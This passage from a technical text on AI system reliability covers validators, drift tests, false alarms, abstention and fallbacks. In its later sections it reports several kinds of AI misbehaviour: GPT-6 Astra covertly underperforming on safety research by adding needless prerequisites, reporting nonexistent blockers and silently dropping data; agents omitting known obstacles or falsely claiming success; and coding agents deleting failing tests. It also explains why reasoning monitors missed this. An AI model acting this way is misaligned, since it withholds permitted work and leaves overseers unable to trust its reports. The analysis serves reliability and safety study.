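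When agents hit a rate limit, they recovered in 6% of trials if the error message said "Wait before retrying.", which Xu and Wu took from a real server. Naming the call to repeat raised this to 88%. Agents recovered in 5% of trials when the message stated only the cause, but in 59% when it said only "Operation failed.", presumably because agents that did not know about the limit tried again. This is a weak argument for vague errors, since the simulated service accepted a repeated call at once and a real one might not. When the agent's own call was at fault, such as when it lacked a field, the wording made almost no difference.

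All of this assumes that the tool returns an error. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) includes servers that do not return runtime errors as error objects and servers whose output does not match their declared structure.

### Schema validation

The shallowest check compares output with a schema, a machine-readable list of fields, types and limits. Some model providers restrict generation so the output must fit a schema. Other systems put the schema in the prompt, validate the reply, and send any error back to the model and ask it to try again.

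Verma studied the second method in 3,997 attempts by nine OpenAI and Anthropic models, of which 1,126 failed. In the most common failure, the model produced JSON, a standard text format for structured data, but wrapped it in the marks that display text as code. The validator then reported only that the text was not valid JSON. When Verma removed the wrapping from 681 such replies, only 48.0% passed. Most of the rest had a field that was too long, which the validator had not reported, so a model that fixed only the reported error would have failed again. A validator could remove the wrapping, check the contents and report both problems, although Verma did not test whether fuller feedback improves the next attempt.

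A reply can satisfy the schema and still be wrong. Li (2026), in *When JSON Is Not Enough*, gave 300 restaurant orders to four open models. With the provider's schema mode on, every reply fitted the schema. The best model, GPT-OSS 120B, got 81.3% of the orders exactly right, and the smallest, Gemma-2-2B, got 2.0%. Qwen3-30B turned "Two vegan bowls, only one with avocado" into two bowls with avocado. Gemma accepted an order for satay noodles from a customer with a peanut allergy.

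Stronger models narrow the gap between valid and correct output but don't close it. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on extracting facts from documents and transcripts. GPT-5.4 followed the schema in 99.3% of its replies, but only 79.8% of its values matched the reference answer. That measure is harsh, since it counts "United States" as wrong where the reference has "American". The test also turned off the models' reasoning where possible. *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (2026) recommends reporting validity and correctness separately, so that readers don't mistake a high validity score for correctness.

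### Semantic validators

A semantic validator checks the output's meaning against rules or data from the system's field. In Li's restaurant, it would look up each dish in the menu and compare the ingredients with the customer's allergies. Li recommends refusing the order if the validator itself fails, and asking the customer to clarify safety-critical details instead of repairing them automatically.

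In the revenue example, a validator that accepts any daily total between $10,000 and $100,000 would pass both the correct $48,750 and the wrong $32,000. The row count catches the error because it comes from the file's header and does not depend on how much of the file the tool read. *Maat* (2026), a system of fixed checks for groups of AI agents, has the same weakness as the validator. It can enforce a payout limit or a permitted discount, but a false statement passes if no rule covers it.

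*Planning for Mistakes*, a textbook chapter on machine learning in software products, explains why independent evidence is so useful. If a program could easily tell whether a model's prediction was right, the system would hardly need the model, so a checker often has to rely on indirect signs. In the chapter's example, a model controls a train's speed, and a separate controller, which doesn't have to work out the right speed, brakes if a gyroscope shows the train leaning too far in a curve.

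Few systems check meaning thoroughly. In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 496 places where 40 popular open-source agent systems call a language model. One AI agent listed the conditions each call needed, using a description of the call's purpose and without seeing the code. Another extracted the conditions that the code enforced, and human reviewers checked the work of both. The code checked something both before and after 82% of calls, but only 5.3% of calls met every expected condition. A call fails that standard if it misses a single condition, so the median is a better guide to ordinary practice. The median call met a third of its conditions.

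Most of the existing checks tested the form of a reply, such as whether it could be parsed. STORM, a research tool, asks a model whether a topic is appropriate and requests "Yes." or "No." with a reason. The code rejects the topic only if the reply begins with "No", so a lower-case "no" or a refusal to answer counts as approval. Gemini CLI has an optional checker that asks a model whether an action complies with a security policy. If the reply is empty or unreadable, or the request fails, the checker allows the action. Weng and colleagues found that two later guards would have blocked the action if the checker had raised an error, but the checker turned every error into an approval.

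### Quality gates

Some output, such as a paragraph or a set of passages, can't be checked against an exact rule. A quality gate scores this output and blocks or flags it if the score falls below a threshold. Paul and Nandy placed one gate between the retriever and the language model. It required the retrieved passages to have an average similarity to the question of at least 0.62. A second gate checked whether the model's answer was consistent with those passages.

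The first gate would have caught the mismatched embedding models, which lowered average similarity from 0.78 to 0.41. A partial failure is harder to catch. If three of five passages score 0.78 and the other two are irrelevant and score 0.41, the average is 0.63 and the set passes. Paul and Nandy describe an incident of roughly this kind, in which an index rebuild left 40% of the retrieved documents irrelevant and nobody noticed for eleven days. Testing the lowest score instead of the average would catch more of these cases, but it would also flag many good sets that include one weak passage.

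Similarity also measures whether a passage is on the right topic, not whether it contains the answer, so the passages in the earlier fundraising example could have passed this gate. The consistency gate is meant to catch that kind of error, but it takes longer to run and usually needs a second model, which can make its own mistakes.

### Tests for a shift in the inputs

Each check so far judges one output at a time. A statistical test can compare batches and show that the inputs have changed, even if each input looks normal. Engineers call this drift or distribution shift.

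The usual tool is a two-sample test. Suppose the retailer's engineers record the best similarity score for each of 200 questions in a normal week, then do the same this week. In the first sample 35% of scores are below 0.6, and in the second 55% are, a gap of 0.20. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest such gap at any score *z*:

*D* = max over *z* of |*F*₁(*z*) − *F*₂(*z*)|

Here *F*₁(*z*) and *F*₂(*z*) are the fractions of the first and second samples at or below *z*. If nothing has changed, two samples of 200 will differ by more than about 0.136 only 5% of the time, so a gap of 0.20 triggers an alarm.

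Most systems track more than one measurement. Ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which in this case raises the required gap from 0.136 to about 0.173. Maximum mean discrepancy tests many dimensions at once by comparing how similar items are within each sample with how similar they are across the two samples. A program shuffles the items between the samples many times and recalculates the result each time to find how large a difference chance could produce.

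Rabanser and colleagues compared these methods on image classifiers in 2018. The best method applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to the probabilities that an existing classifier assigned to each label. It detected 19% of their simulated shifts from 10 images, 47% from 100 and 79% from 10,000. Small shifts needed by far the most data, so a drift test would be slow to detect a subtle change in a system with few users.

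Many detectable shifts were harmless. One test distinguished two sets of photographs of objects taken from different angles, but the classifier handled both sets equally well. Another found a difference between the training and test images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, because the sixes had a slightly different slant. To separate harmful shifts from harmless ones, Rabanser and colleagues trained a second classifier to pick out the most unusual new images, had those labelled, and measured the original model's accuracy on them.

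Later methods are designed to detect harm more directly. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) generates many slightly different versions of a classifier's last layer, which mostly agree with the original model on familiar inputs. The monitor raises an alarm when the strongest disagreement on new inputs exceeds a level that familiar inputs rarely reach. This method needs no labelled data after deployment, but its guarantee depends on assumptions about the kind of shift. It also requires access to the model's internal layers, which users of a commercial language model do not have. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests whether the model's average loss has risen too far above its original level, with a guaranteed limit on false alarms.

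An average can also hide a serious change in one group of inputs. *DriftGuard* (2026), which monitors filters for toxic language, therefore tracks high-risk groups separately. The retailer could do the same for questions about refunds, which might change completely but be too small a share of all questions to affect the average.

### Measured effects

Paul and Nandy tested three of these boundary checks by fault injection, deliberately causing faults to see how a system responds. Their testbed had six components: a query router, a retriever, a reranker that reorders the retrieved passages, a language model (GPT-4o-mini or Llama-3.1-8B), a tool executor with four tools, and an orchestrator. They designed 23 fault scenarios, one for each type of failure in their incident collection, and ran each 100 times with and without each protection. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals, in percentage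 points.

| Check | Effect | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| Typed interfaces | Removed 92% (±3) of integration failures | 5–15 ms per boundary |
| Semantic validators | Caught 81% (±7) of semantic errors that passed schema validation | 80–150 ms |
| Quality gates | Caught 73% (±6) of silent degradation | 120 ms per request (median) |

These percentages refer to different kinds of failure, so they can't be used to rank the checks. Typed interfaces seem to offer the best trade-off, since they add little delay and remove most errors of form. The consistency check causes most of the gates' delay. For systems that must respond quickly, Paul and Nandy suggest making only high-stakes answers wait for the gate. Other answers would go out while the gate runs, with any alarm raised afterwards.

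They caution that the figures come from one architecture under controlled conditions. Systems with 20 or more components, nested agents or people in the loop can fail in ways the testbed did not include. The experiment also could not measure how well the checks handle unanticipated faults, because the injected faults came from the same list of failure types that the protections were meant to address.

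Wu's record of a working assistant suggests that boundary checks are much better at stopping known failures from recurring than at catching new ones. Wu reviewed 15 incidents and asked whether the automatic checks in place at the time could have caught each one. They could not have fully caught any of them, and 12 involved a category of problem that no check had ever covered. The checks Wu added afterwards would block a repeat of 13 of the 15.

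### Why most alarms can be false

Paul and Nandy do not report how often their gates flagged good output. This matters a great deal when faults are rare. Assume that 0.5% of requests are faulty and that the gate wrongly flags 2% of sound ones. Out of 10,000 requests, 50 are faulty and the gate catches 73% of them, or 36.5 on average. It also flags 2% of the 9,950 sound requests, which is 199. The share of alarms that are correct is:

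(0.005 × 0.73) / (0.005 × 0.73 + 0.995 × 0.02) ≈ 15%

About five of every six alarms are false, even though the gate correctly passes about 98% of sound requests. If 5% of requests were faulty, 66% of the same gate's alarms would be correct. A gate can therefore perform very well in a fault-injection test, where faults are common by design, but raise mostly false alarms in use.

People soon stop responding to alarms like these. *Planning for Mistakes* describes "notification fatigue", in which users who see too many prompts dismiss them without reading them. Engineers also ignore or disable the monitor, according to Singh (2026) in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*. Singh simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data that did not change. The population stability index, a popular measure, sorts values into bins and compares each bin's share of the new data with its share of the reference data.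 With its usual threshold and 50 records a day, it raised an alarm on all 30 days, because the shares vary a lot by chance when 50 records are spread over ten bins. It raised an alarm on about 12 days with 150 records a day, and on fewer than one with 250. Maximum mean discrepancy had almost no false alarms at any sample size, but with its default settings it also missed nearly every real shift.

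Engineers can set a threshold based on how many false alarms they will tolerate. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), which monitors decisions made by language models, simulates streams of decisions without any shift and sets each alarm level so that at most 5% of the streams trigger it. The simulation has to resemble real use. *Recursive Governance* (2026) warns against the common shortcut of splitting the reference data in half and measuring how much the halves differ. If there are 1,000 reference examples but the monitor looks at only 50 recent ones at a time, the real comparison has about five times the sampling variance of the comparison between halves, so a threshold based on the halves would be far too low and would cause too many false alarms.

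The right number of false alarms also depends on how much harm each one does. In the example above, the gate produces about 5.5 false alarms for each fault it catches, so it is worth having only if catching a fault prevents more than 5.5 times the harm a false alarm causes. That is probably true for a wrong figure in a financial report but not for a clumsy product description. The response to an alarm matters too, because a gate that blocks everything it flags would stop 199 good answers along with about 37 bad ones.

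A second check on the flagged requests can help. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, 87% of the remaining alarms would be correct. But the two checks together would catch only 53% of faults. Checks that rely on similar models or data are also unlikely to be independent.

### Alerts that survive the failure

An alert must not depend on the component it reports on, because a failure in that component could then stop the alert from reaching anyone. Wu adopted this rule after the nine-hour gateway outage in which all three alarms failed. Alerts about the gateway now travel by a second messaging route that the gateway cannot take down. A health check should follow the path of real requests, which the Azure heartbeats did not, but the alert it triggers should avoid that path.

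The monitor can fail as well. One of Wu's monitoring scripts stopped working for seven days, and nothing was checking it. The script now updates a file each time it runs, and an independent job raises an alarm if the file gets too old. In the retailer's system, a small service on a separate machine could receive a signal from the coordinating program every minute and call an engineer if the signals stopped. The service would need its own network connection and login, since an expired password shared with the main system would disable both.

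## Getting a learned model to report its own failure

The checks described so far test a model's output from outside. A model can also flag a likely error itself by declining to answer, which researchers call abstention. Abstention is a loud failure because the coordinating program can detect that it has no answer and pass the question to a person. But the employee then has to find the figure some other way, and some of the withheld answers would have been right.

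### Coverage, selective risk and Chow's rule

Coverage is the share of inputs that a model answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. If the model gives each answer a confidence score, which estimates the probability that the answer is right, engineers can set a threshold and let through only answers that score above it. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the scores are informative, also lowers selective risk. Plotting selective risk against coverage at every threshold gives the risk–coverage curve.

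In this hypothetical example, the retailer's staff ask 1,000 questions. The model has a 98% chance of being right on each of 400 questions, 92% on each of 300, 70% on each of 200 and 40% on each of the remaining 100. The table shows four points on the model's curve. The last column uses a penalty of 10 units for a wrong answer and 1 for an abstention.

| Answer if the chance of being right is at least | Coverage | Selective risk | Total cost |
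|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40% | 2.0% | 680 |
| 90% | 70% | 4.6% | 620 |
| 50% | 90% | 10.2% | 1,020 |
| 0% (always answer) | 100% | 15.2% | 1,520 |

The best threshold follows from the two costs. Let a wrong answer cost c_w, an abstention cost c_a and a right answer nothing. Answering then costs (1 − *p*) × c_w on average, while abstaining always costs c_a. Answering is at least as cheap when

(1 − *p*) × c_w ≤ c_a, or *p* ≥ 1 − c_a/c_w

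This is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow. With c_w = 10 and c_a = 1, the model should answer only if it has at least a 90% chance of being right, which is why the 90% row has the lowest total. Raising the threshold to 95% would avoid 24 wrong answers and lower the total by 240 units, but the 300 extra abstentions would raise it by 300.

The threshold depends on the use as well as the model. If a wrong answer is only twice as bad as no answer, as it might be for a draft product description, the threshold falls to 50%. A model cannot infer the right threshold from the question alone, so the designer has to state in its instructions how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, or apply the threshold in the coordinating program.

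### What overconfidence does to the rule

Chow's rule requires the true probability, but the system has only the model's estimate. Suppose the model reports 95% confidence on the 200 questions that it gets right 70% of the time. It then answers all of them at an average cost of 3 units each, instead of abstaining at 1 unit each, which raises the total cost from 620 to 1,020. A model that reported at least 90% confidence on everything would cost 1,520. Both are worse for the retailer than a model that never answered, which would cost 1,000.

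Engineers can repair some of this with past questions whose answers they know. If answers reported at 95% are right only 70% of the time, a program can replace 95% with 70%. This recalibration works fully only if good and bad answers receive different scores. Suppose the model also reports 95% on the 300 questions in the 92% group. The merged group of 500 is 83% accurate, so the recalibrated rule declines all of them and the total cost is 680. That is much better than 1,020, but the system now declines 300 questions that were worth answering, and no threshold can separate them from the other 200.

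### Why models learn to guess

Most tests of knowledge give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". In Chow's terms, c_a equals c_w, so the threshold is zero and the model should always guess. Even an answer with a 10% chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, which is more than the zero for abstaining. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding outputs that score well, also encourages guessing if the reward depends only on whether the final answer is right. Developers further encourage guessing when they choose between versions of a model by accuracy.

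Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, propose recording a success when a system detects that its reasoning is incomplete or unsupported and either abstains or refers the matter to a person. A scoring rule still has to penalize abstaining somewhat, or a model could score well by declining everything.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, uses a compromise in its AA-Omniscience test. According to its *All evaluations*, the test's main index rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and does not penalise declining. Right and wrong answers have equal weight, so a score of 0 means that a model gave equal numbers of each. A wrong answer scores two points lower than a right one, and an abstention scores one point lower, so answering raises a model's expected score whenever the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. The index therefore still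 favours giving an answer with a 60% chance of being right, which would be too unreliable for the retailer's revenue figures.

### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, rather than declined, among those it did not answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, where effort is the setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reports 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort and 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had a rate of 4%. Some of the gap between Carbon and the two models at maximum effort may come from the difference in effort settings.

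The hallucination rate measured for Google's models fell from 88% to 11% in a year. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported the 88% figure for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, on the original version of the test, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Artificial Analysis has since revised the test, so the old and new figures are only roughly comparable, but the revision alone probably doesn't explain such a large fall.

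A low hallucination rate does not guarantee a low selective risk. Gemini 3 Pro answered 53% of the questions correctly and had an 88% hallucination rate on the remaining 47%, so it answered about 94% of all questions and got 44% of those answers wrong. Claude 4.1 Opus had a much lower hallucination rate but answered only 36% of the questions correctly. That accuracy and its index score of 4.8 imply that about 46% of the answers it gave were wrong, nearly the same share as for Gemini 3 Pro.

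Gemini 4 Carbon improved on both counts. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports an index score of 54. With the 11% hallucination rate, this implies that the model answered about 63% of the questions and got about 7% of those wrong. By Chow's rule, that could still be too many errors for some uses. A single score is also only one point on the risk–coverage curve, so it cannot show whether GPT-6.2 Astra would do as well with a stricter threshold.

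### Agents that leave out obstacles

An agent that carries out a task should report any doubt about its answer, and also tell the user which part of the work remains undone if a file was missing or a tool refused a request. OpenAI tested for this before it released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that both models scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

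Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's system card for the models, which says they left "known obstacles" out of their reports. Since the models had already come across these problems, better error messages from the tools would probably not have helped. OpenAI found that adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. A company that calls the same models from its own program doesn't get those instructions and would have to write its own.

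A model's unreliable reports on its own work had already contributed to the cancellation of one release. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal interview with OpenAI's head of safety systems, describes a model that had become less likely to stop before finishing a task but was less reliable when explaining what it had done. The model also went beyond what users had authorised.

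### Covert underperformance

An agent can also hold back work it is able to do. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defined covert actions as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, found such actions in several leading models of the time, in situations they had built to test for them.

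OpenAI's researchers encountered this problem in August 2026, when GPT-6 Astra was adding unnecessary prerequisites to safety research tasks, abandoning solutions that worked, and reporting blockers that did not exist or that it had caused itself. A project on measuring sabotage by models made no progress for days until the researcher switched to another model. OpenAI published its investigation in November as *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*.

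The main experiment used pairs of coding tasks with technically identical code, according to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Only the names, comments and documentation differed, so one version looked like AI safety research and the other like AI capabilities research. A checklist hidden from the model measured how much of each task it completed. Astra completed about 10% of the items under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, showed essentially no gap.

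OpenAI then removed some of the runs to see what accounted for the six-point difference:

| Runs removed | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| None | 6 points |
| Open refusals | 5 points |
| Also runs whose reasoning stated a decision to withhold help | 4.7 points |
| Also runs whose reasoning expressed even a brief ethical doubt | 0.75 points |

These figures help explain why OpenAI's monitors, which read the model's written reasoning, mostly missed the behaviour. Runs with a stated decision to withhold help accounted for only about 0.3 points of the gap. A monitor could flag any ethical doubt instead, but it would raise many more alarms. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's figures from its employees' daily use of Codex, where Astra's reasoning expressed ethical doubt in 7.9% of safety-related requests and an explicit decision to withhold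 help without telling the user in 0.25%. Nobody knows how much of the work in the 7.9% was worse because of the doubt.

In one published case, a researcher asked Astra to export data that included a grading model's reasoning. Astra left the reasoning out and decided not to mention this in its summary. In other cases, it dropped some samples from a safety evaluation or narrowed the scope of an analysis without reporting it. A researcher who trusts such a report may conclude that a method does not work when the model never properly tried it.

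OpenAI found no sign in Astra's reasoning of a strategy to hide its abilities or obstruct safety research, and considers excessive caution the simplest explanation. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, suggested that safety research resembles the requests models learn to refuse, but not closely enough to trigger an open refusal. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, objected that an aligned model would simply tell the user it did not want to help. Hobbhahn may well be right about the cause, but that does not resolve Nanda's objection, which is about the concealment. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors.

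The gap grew from almost nothing to six points during reinforcement learning. IT之家 reports that in certain tests, one of the graders in that training scored covert withholding higher than open refusal or full completion. OpenAI has not established that this grader caused the behaviour. If it contributed, the training rewarded hidden failure over visible failure, much as accuracy scores reward guessing over abstaining.

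Instructions work less reliably here than they did for the omitted obstacles. When OpenAI told Astra to be careful, the gap between the two framings grew by 50%. The Codex instructions were about what the model should report, whereas a general instruction to be careful probably gave a hesitant model more reason to hold back.

### Agents that finish with the wrong result

Some agents report success when the task has failed. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), from Microsoft and several universities, built a sandbox called ThinkingBox to measure how often agents produce the right result. They wrote 507 office tasks for five fictional companies, including a shop, a hotel chain and a bank. In each task, an agent talks to a simulated user, follows a company policy and changes records through tools. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the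 correct final state and rejects any wrong, missing or extra change. Each model attempted every task 20 times.

Claude Opus 5 did best, with 66.5% of its runs correct, but it completed only 241 of the 507 tasks in all 20 attempts. Li and colleagues then asked whether simpler signs of completion would have revealed the failures. They took 79,853 failed runs by 12 models and applied three increasingly strict tests:

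| Sign of completion | Share of failed runs that showed it |
|---|---|
| The agent marked the task as finished and asked no further question | 84.9% |
| It had also called a tool that changes records | 80.9% |
| The last tool reply also contained no explicit error | 67.2% |

A run may end cleanly without claiming success, so these figures do not measure how often agents falsely claimed it. They do show that a clean ending is weak evidence of success. Even if all 41,827 correct runs by the 12 models passed the strictest test, at least 56% of the runs that passed it would still have been failures. The 12 models together succeeded in only 34% of runs, so this share would be lower for the best of them.

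In one failed run, a bank employee with read-only access to an administration panel had been promoted and asked for permission to make changes. The agent checked the employee's role and tried to grant the new access, but the tool returned an error, "Employee already has access to this application". The agent then falsely told the employee that it had updated the access. The database still held only the read-only permission, and the agent had not created the required support ticket. It should have revoked the old permission before granting the new one. The tool's failure was visible, but the error message did not include the fix and could be misread as confirmation that the employee already had the requested access.

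In another run, the agent gave a true account but still got the result wrong. A customer of the shop asked for an update on a support ticket about a missing parcel. The agent found the ticket and accurately described its status, and the customer thanked it. Company policy required the agent to put the ticket on hold while the carrier investigated, but it never did. Honesty could not have exposed this failure, because an agent can only report failures it has recognised.

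Most failures by the strongest models involved a problem with a tool. Li and colleagues put 97.0% of GPT-6 Astra's failures and 96.4% of Claude Opus 5's in a category for tool errors, unmet preconditions and unsuccessful lookups from which the agent did not recover. They assigned this label before considering any other, so it includes runs that also had other problems.

*LegacyWorld* (2026) uses a similar test for agents that operate old software through its windows and menus. It describes an "invalid success", in which an agent considered its task finished but left patient records in an invalid state. It also shows how a measure of safety can reward inaction. In one condition, every run by GPT-5.4 either completed the task correctly or left the monitored records unharmed, but only 3.6% of the runs succeeded. This is equivalent to very low selective risk at almost no coverage, and either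 number is of little use without the other.

The trainer Jason Gorman (2026) describes the same pattern in coding agents. In *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy*, he argues that many people who believe their agents can work unattended for days have not noticed the failures. He lists familiar tricks, such as deleting a failing test or writing code that returns the exact value needed to pass a test. The post is an opinion piece without its own data. Parris's scan found more error-hiding code in files attributed to AI tools. It is better evidence on code that conceals exceptions, though it does not show that any agent meant to conceal them.

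### Training for honest reports

Training can make honest reports more common only if a false report earns less than an admission of failure. Suppose an agent has failed and knows it. If it admits this, it receives a reward of 0. If it claims success, it receives 1 when the grader believes the claim and loses *k* when the grader detects the falsehood. If the grader catches a share *d* of false claims, the average reward for making one is

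(1 − *d*) − *d* × *k*

The expected reward for a false claim falls below zero only if *d* is greater than 1/(1 + *k*). Without a penalty, a false claim never earns less reward than an admission. With a penalty as large as the reward for success, the grader has to catch more than half of all false claims, and with a penalty nine times as large it has to catch more than a tenth. A heavy penalty can make up for a weak grader, but it also punishes honest agents whose claims are wrongly marked as false. It does not deter kinds of falsehood that the grader never detects.

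A grader that can inspect the database has an advantage over one that reads only the agent's report. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, with reinforcement learning, using their database checks as the reward. Its share of correct runs rose from 51.7% to 60.8%, compared with 58.3% for GPT-6 Astra.

This training made failures rarer, but it gave the model little reason to report them. For 477 of the 507 tasks, the score doesn't depend on what the agent tells the user. A failed run scores zero whether the agent admits the failure or hides it, and a successful run scores full marks even if the agent describes it wrongly. Li and colleagues accepted this to keep the scoring consistent, since judging the messages would require another language model whose verdicts could vary. Requiring the agent to end each run by marking a fixed field "complete" or "incomplete" might partly solve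 this. The sandbox already records whether each run succeeded, so a program could check the field against that record without another language model.

### Checking the result instead of the report

A live system can also check the result directly and ignore the agent's account. Suppose the retailer lets its assistant correct mistakes in the sales records. After each correction, a separate program could read the row back from the database and compare it with the request. It would confirm the change to the employee only if the two matched.

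*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) applies this idea to workflows with several steps. The next step starts only if the saved business data are right and a separate completion record confirms them. To test crash recovery, new processes read the data and the record from storage in 1,080 checks. They could safely continue if an earlier process had saved a success, and they stopped if that process had exited before its change took effect.

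The method can also block correct work. In 90 runs, the process saved the right data but exited before it saved the completion record, and the workflow did not continue. If the data and the record are in the same database, writing them in a single transaction would prevent this. Otherwise, someone has to examine the blocked runs. For a payment or a change of access, that delay is usually much less harmful than continuing after a false success.

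*StateM* (2026), a program that controls an agent's steps on computing tasks, uses a check of this kind to improve the agent's work as well as catch its failures. One task is to set up a server that publishes files from a code repository. Before handing over the work, the agent must copy the repository, make a change, upload it and fetch the resulting page, as a user would. GPT-5.5 failed all five attempts at this task without StateM and passed all five with it, although StateM gave the model no new ability to configure servers. On another task, installing Windows 3.11, successes rose from three in five attempts to five in five. These are examples of tasks where StateM helped, so they do not show its average effect.

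All these checks need a definition of the right result. Li and colleagues left out workflows with several defensible outcomes because they could not have compared those outcomes with a single correct database. A program can check whether a permission exists or a page loads, but it cannot check in the same way whether an agent has made a serious attempt at a research problem. OpenAI could measure Astra's underperformance because it had prepared hidden lists of graded items, which ordinary research tasks do not have.

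For work of that kind, repeating a sample of tasks with a different model may be the most practical check. Changing the model got OpenAI's stalled project moving. The comparison takes more work than reading the agent's report and can fail if both models share a reluctance, but it does not depend on either model to report it.

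## Stopping compared with graceful degradation

When a component reports a failure, its caller can stop and pass the error on, or carry on with reduced service. Engineers at Amazon and Cloudflare have published detailed accounts of outages that show how either choice can go wrong. At Amazon, a fallback turned a small failure into a very large one. At Cloudflare, a program crashed when it could have carried on with little harm.

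### The argument against fallbacks

In an article for Amazon Web Services, the engineer Jacob Gabrielson explains why Amazon almost never uses fallbacks. He distinguishes them from retries, which repeat the same operation, and from failover, which sends it to another copy of the same service.

Gabrielson's simplest example is a program that requests memory and gets none. Most programs then exit. A programmer could add a second routine that finds space on a slower disk, but Gabrielson sees several problems with this. A realistic test would have to run the machine out of memory at the exact moment the program needs the second routine. That routine can fail too. It must also have some drawback, or the program would use it all the time, so the customer gets a slow application on a machine that is already out of memory. And since the routine may not run for years, its author will probably have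 forgotten how it works by the time a bug appears. On a single machine, Gabrielson usually prefers to let the program crash.

The same problems are worse in a system of many machines, as Amazon learned around 2001. Its retail website had begun to show an up-to-date shipping speed for every product, and some pages listed 25 or more products. The supply-chain database that held the speeds could not keep up with so many queries, so the engineers gave each web server a cache, a separate process that stored the answers. They designed the servers to query the database directly if the cache failed.

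This worked for months. Then all the caches failed at around the same time, and every web server queried the database at once. The database locked up. Every web server process was waiting for it, so no page on the site would load. Amazon's fulfilment centres, which pack and send orders, needed the same database, so they also stopped work worldwide until engineers fixed the problem.

An ordinary test would have missed this. Suppose 100 web servers each normally send 5% of their lookups to the database and answer the rest from their own caches. If one cache fails, that server sends all its lookups to the database, and the total database load rises by 19%. The database can probably cope, so the test passes. If all 100 caches fail, the load rises twentyfold.

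Without the fallback, customers would have seen product pages with no shipping speeds. That would also have been graceful degradation, since only the failed part would have stopped. The outage is therefore strong evidence against fallbacks that put extra load on something other components need, but much weaker evidence against fallbacks that do less work than the main mechanism. For example, if the retailer's sales tool returns last month's stored total, it puts no extra load on the sales records.

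Some AI systems use the same kind of fallback as Amazon's. LiteLLM, which makes a gateway between applications and model providers, keeps rate limits and cached data in a fast store called Redis. In an April 2026 post, LiteLLM describes a complete Redis failure as the easy case, because Redis operations fail quickly and the gateway uses the database instead. This is safe only if the database can handle the load from every copy of the gateway at once, and LiteLLM runs more than 100. LiteLLM considers a slow Redis harder to deal with, because it still accepts connections but each operation takes 20 to 30 seconds to time out.

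Code that handles failures can also contain bugs that never appear in normal operation. Pandey and Singh describe a gateway that limited the number of requests in progress by counting them. When a provider returned an error, the gateway skipped the line that lowered the count, so each failure used up a little more of the limit until the gateway refused every request. Pandey and Singh observe that developers test such mechanisms mostly while providers are healthy, although the mechanisms matter most when a provider is failing.

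Gabrielson's first alternative is to put the effort into making the main mechanism more reliable. Another is to return the error and let the caller retry. Amazon also sends data to machines before they ask for it. For example, it pushes login credentials to its customers' virtual servers, and the credentials stay valid for many hours, so the servers keep working if the next delivery fails. Where a second mechanism is essential, Gabrielson recommends running it all the time and using its answers as often as the first one's, so that any bug in it appears during normal operation, while the first mechanism still works.

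### When reduced service is better than none

Gabrielson's own article contains a good case for degradation. If an airport's display boards fail, staff write the flights on whiteboards. The whiteboards are hard to read, quickly go out of date and may contain mistakes, but passengers still have to find their gates. He asks why anyone would accept a worse mechanism, and here people accept it because the better one has stopped working and they cannot wait for it.

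Degradation also makes sense when the failed component is less important than the service that depends on it. On 12 June 2025, Google's cloud services failed around the world because of a program called Service Control, which checks requests against customers' quotas and policies. According to Google's incident report, which its customer Ventrata reproduced on a status page, a new policy with blank fields spread worldwide within seconds, and Service Control crashed repeatedly when it read the blank fields. Google said that the check would fail open in future, so requests will go through unchecked if it breaks. A few customers may exceed their quotas during a failure, but that does much less harm than a worldwide outage.

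In other systems, one part can fail while the rest still gives correct results. Brooker's *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?* describes a database split alphabetically across three groups of machines. If the group for names from A to H is overloaded, the database can still serve Jane and Tracy. A circuit breaker that treats the whole database as failed would cut them off too.

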